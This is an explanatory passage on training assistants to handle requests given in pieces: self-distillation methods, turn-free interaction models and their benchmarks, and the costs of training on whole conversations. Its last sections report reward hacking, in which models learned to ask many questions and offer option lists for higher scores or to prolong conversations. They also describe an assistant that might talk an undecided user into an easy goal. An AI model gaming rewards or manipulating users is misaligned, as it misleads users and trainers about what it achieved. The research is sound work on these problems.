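Self-distillation uses a model's skill with complete requests to improve how it handles requests that arrive in pieces. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the complete request. Another copy, the student, sees the same information spread over a conversation and is trained to answer more like the teacher.

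Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, do this in two stages, starting with imitation. They split school maths problems into pieces and write an example reply for each turn. In these replies, the assistant puts off answering or asks for something specific until the last piece arrives, then solves the problem. Training on these replies taught the models to wait, but also made them put off answering too often.

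In the second stage, the student goes through the conversation and writes its own replies along the way. At the end, the training program takes an answer that the original model wrote to the complete request. For each token in that answer, it compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to every possible next token:

loss = the average of D(teacher, student) over the tokens of the answer.

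D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and increases the more they differ. Lowering the loss therefore teaches the student to answer as if it had received everything in one message.

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on maths problems given one piece at a time rose from 44.7% to 55.6% after the first stage and 71.7% after the second, close to the 71.5% it had scored before training when all the pieces came in one list. Across five models, training recovered 75% to 100% of the accuracy lost when problems came in pieces. Most of the models did about as well as before on complete problems, but the smallest, with 3 billion parameters, dropped 7.6 points when the pieces came in a list. Using a larger model as a teacher in the ordinary way did not help. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama taught the 3-billion-parameter one, the smaller model's accuracy fell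 from 39.2% to 30.7%.

### Removing the assistant's own replies

In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame the assistant's earlier replies, which stay in the conversation and influence what it writes next. To test this, they took finished conversations, deleted everything the assistant had written before its final answer, and had the same model answer again.

| Task | With its earlier replies | Without them |
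|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 16.8% | 54.5% |
| Maths | 60.2% | 78.0% |
| Database queries | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| Python functions | 74.4% | 79.9% |

This is stronger evidence than the earlier finding that assistants that answer late tend to score higher, because here only the assistant's replies changed. The replies clearly hurt performance, especially on tool calls. Deleting them removed both wrong answers and ordinary clutter, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

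MAIGO's training uses the same idea. The teacher sees only the user's messages so far in the middle of a conversation, then all of them and a tidy copy of the complete request at the end. When requests came in pieces, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy across four kinds of task rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, but reached only 61.6% without the training on middle turns. Accuracy on complete requests hardly changed (79.3% to 78.6%).

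Chen and colleagues' Intent-Eval benchmark tests suggestions that users accept or reject. In training, they give the student the whole discussion and the teacher a problem that reflects the user's final decision. If the chef considers using two bags of onions instead of four, the teacher's problem has two bags if the chef switches and four otherwise. Average accuracy rose by 10.81 points across four models.

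### Why a better score need not mean waiting

All three methods raise accuracy, but a more accurate assistant can still tell Jay "three hours" before it correctly says "five hours". Chen and colleagues' training and the second stage of *Found in Conversation* both calculate the loss only on the final answer, so neither would correct the "three hours". They might even make that mistake less harmful to the final answer, because the student practises giving good final answers after its own bad early ones.

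MAIGO does train the earlier replies, but its teacher is another copy of the model with a cleaner history. If that copy would also answer too soon after the user's first message, the student learns to do the same. Consistent with this, the trained model's lead on tool calls was 7.1 points when the user had revealed 80% of the details and 30.4 points once the user had revealed all of them, so much of what it learned was how to recover at the end.

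The first stage of *Found in Conversation* is the exception, since it explicitly rewards waiting. The trained models also used up to a third fewer tokens over about the same number of turns, which suggests that short requests for information had replaced long premature answers. But the models learned to wait for a missing piece of information. Every training conversation has a last turn that completes the request, and a judge checks that each specific question asks for something missing and necessary. The newsletter editor's conversation may never have such a turn, and "I've been wondering" isn't a request that lacks a specific detail, such as a number.

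A smaller accuracy gap on sharded requests is therefore no longer good evidence of restraint once a model has trained to close that gap.

### Changing the turn itself

Thinking Machines says turn-taking pushes people out of the work, so it is trying to build models that don't depend on turns. Its interaction models, previewed in May 2026, divide time into 200-millisecond slices. In each slice, the model takes in a little sound, video or text and produces a little output, which may be silence. It can therefore keep listening while it speaks, and stop or change direction when the user interrupts.

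Most voice assistants use a separate component to detect when a person has finished speaking. In an interaction model, the same model that processes the words also tracks whether the speaker is thinking, yielding the turn, correcting themselves or inviting a reply. If an editor says "I've been wondering whether..." and trails off, the model might stay silent for a moment instead of responding immediately.

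Longer tasks go to a second model in the background, along with the whole conversation. The first model keeps talking with the user and brings in the results when they suit what the user is doing. This could reduce the effort wasted on a wrong start, because the user can object while the work is still under way. It could also make wrong starts more common, because the assistant can begin without interrupting the conversation.

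| | Thinking Machines' model | GPT-realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | Gemini-3.1-flash-live, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying | 0.40 seconds | 1.18 seconds | 0.57 seconds |
| Handling of interruptions and other speech, out of 100 | 77.8 | 46.8 | 54.3 |
| Score on a test of spoken conversation | 43.4% | 37.6% | 26.8% |

With its highest reasoning setting, GPT-realtime-2.0 did better on the conversation test (48.5%) but took 1.63 seconds to reply.

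The conversation test measures intelligence and how well a model follows instructions, while the delay and interruption tests measure timing. The interruption test measures whether a model copes when a user interrupts, murmurs agreement or talks to someone else, an ability that would help anyone who thinks aloud. Faster replies score better on the delay test, so a model that gave the editor a few seconds to continue would score worse. None of these tests measures whether a model waits while a user is still working out an idea. After hearing "I've been wondering whether the newsletter should go monthly", a model could correctly recognise that the speaker had finished talking and still be wrong to start on the schedule.

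### What whole-conversation training costs

Simulating future turns takes a lot of computation. With CollabLLM's settings, scoring one reply takes three simulated continuations of two turns each, or six exchanges. Comparing two replies at every turn of a five-turn conversation takes 60 exchanges. The limited-interaction study ran 256 conversations per model update for up to 300 updates, or up to 76,800 conversations. *UserRL* mostly used Qwen3-32B as the simulated user because a stronger model cost too much. Training with GPT-4o as the simulated user generally gave better results, but GPT-4o also played the user in the tests, so the agents may just have adapted to it.

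Distillation takes less compute because it doesn't need to explore many ways a conversation could continue. After training each model on maths, Chen, Wu and Leskovec adapted it to databases or tool calls in at most six hours on one GPU, with no more than 201 examples.

Training can also reward a model for prolonging conversations. *CollabLLM*'s length penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens on code and maths, but the judge could still reward the model for being engaging beyond that point. The trained model averaged 2,370 tokens per maths conversation. *UserRL* allowed 16 turns without penalty, though it warns that prolonged or repetitive questions quickly frustrate people. Its discount on later rewards helps limit this, as does Zhang and colleagues' rule of preferring a direct answer when scores are tied.

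A simulated user doesn't by itself prevent this sort of exploitation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model on whole conversations and found that it learned many of the same tricks as in single-turn training, including asking many questions and offering the user lists of options. The reward was the average of a reward model's scores for the individual replies. Training on whole conversations can therefore still teach an assistant to write each reply for a high score, unless the trainer scores what the user ends up with.

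The simulators also model impatience inaccurately. The limited-interaction study fixed the simulated user's patience before the conversation began, so good questions couldn't affect it. Real people answered fewer questions when the questions were better, perhaps because they felt they had already made themselves clear. The researchers suggest that future simulators should base patience on how much the user still has to communicate.

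A more serious problem arises if the user's goal can change. When the simulated user has a fixed goal, the assistant can earn its reward only by finding out what that goal is. If the user is undecided, it could also earn the reward by talking them into something it can easily deliver. *UserRL* trains its agents in five environments, one of which rewards them for changing the user's mind. An assistant trained this way might persuade the newsletter editor to go monthly, write an excellent announcement, and get full marks from the satisfied editor.
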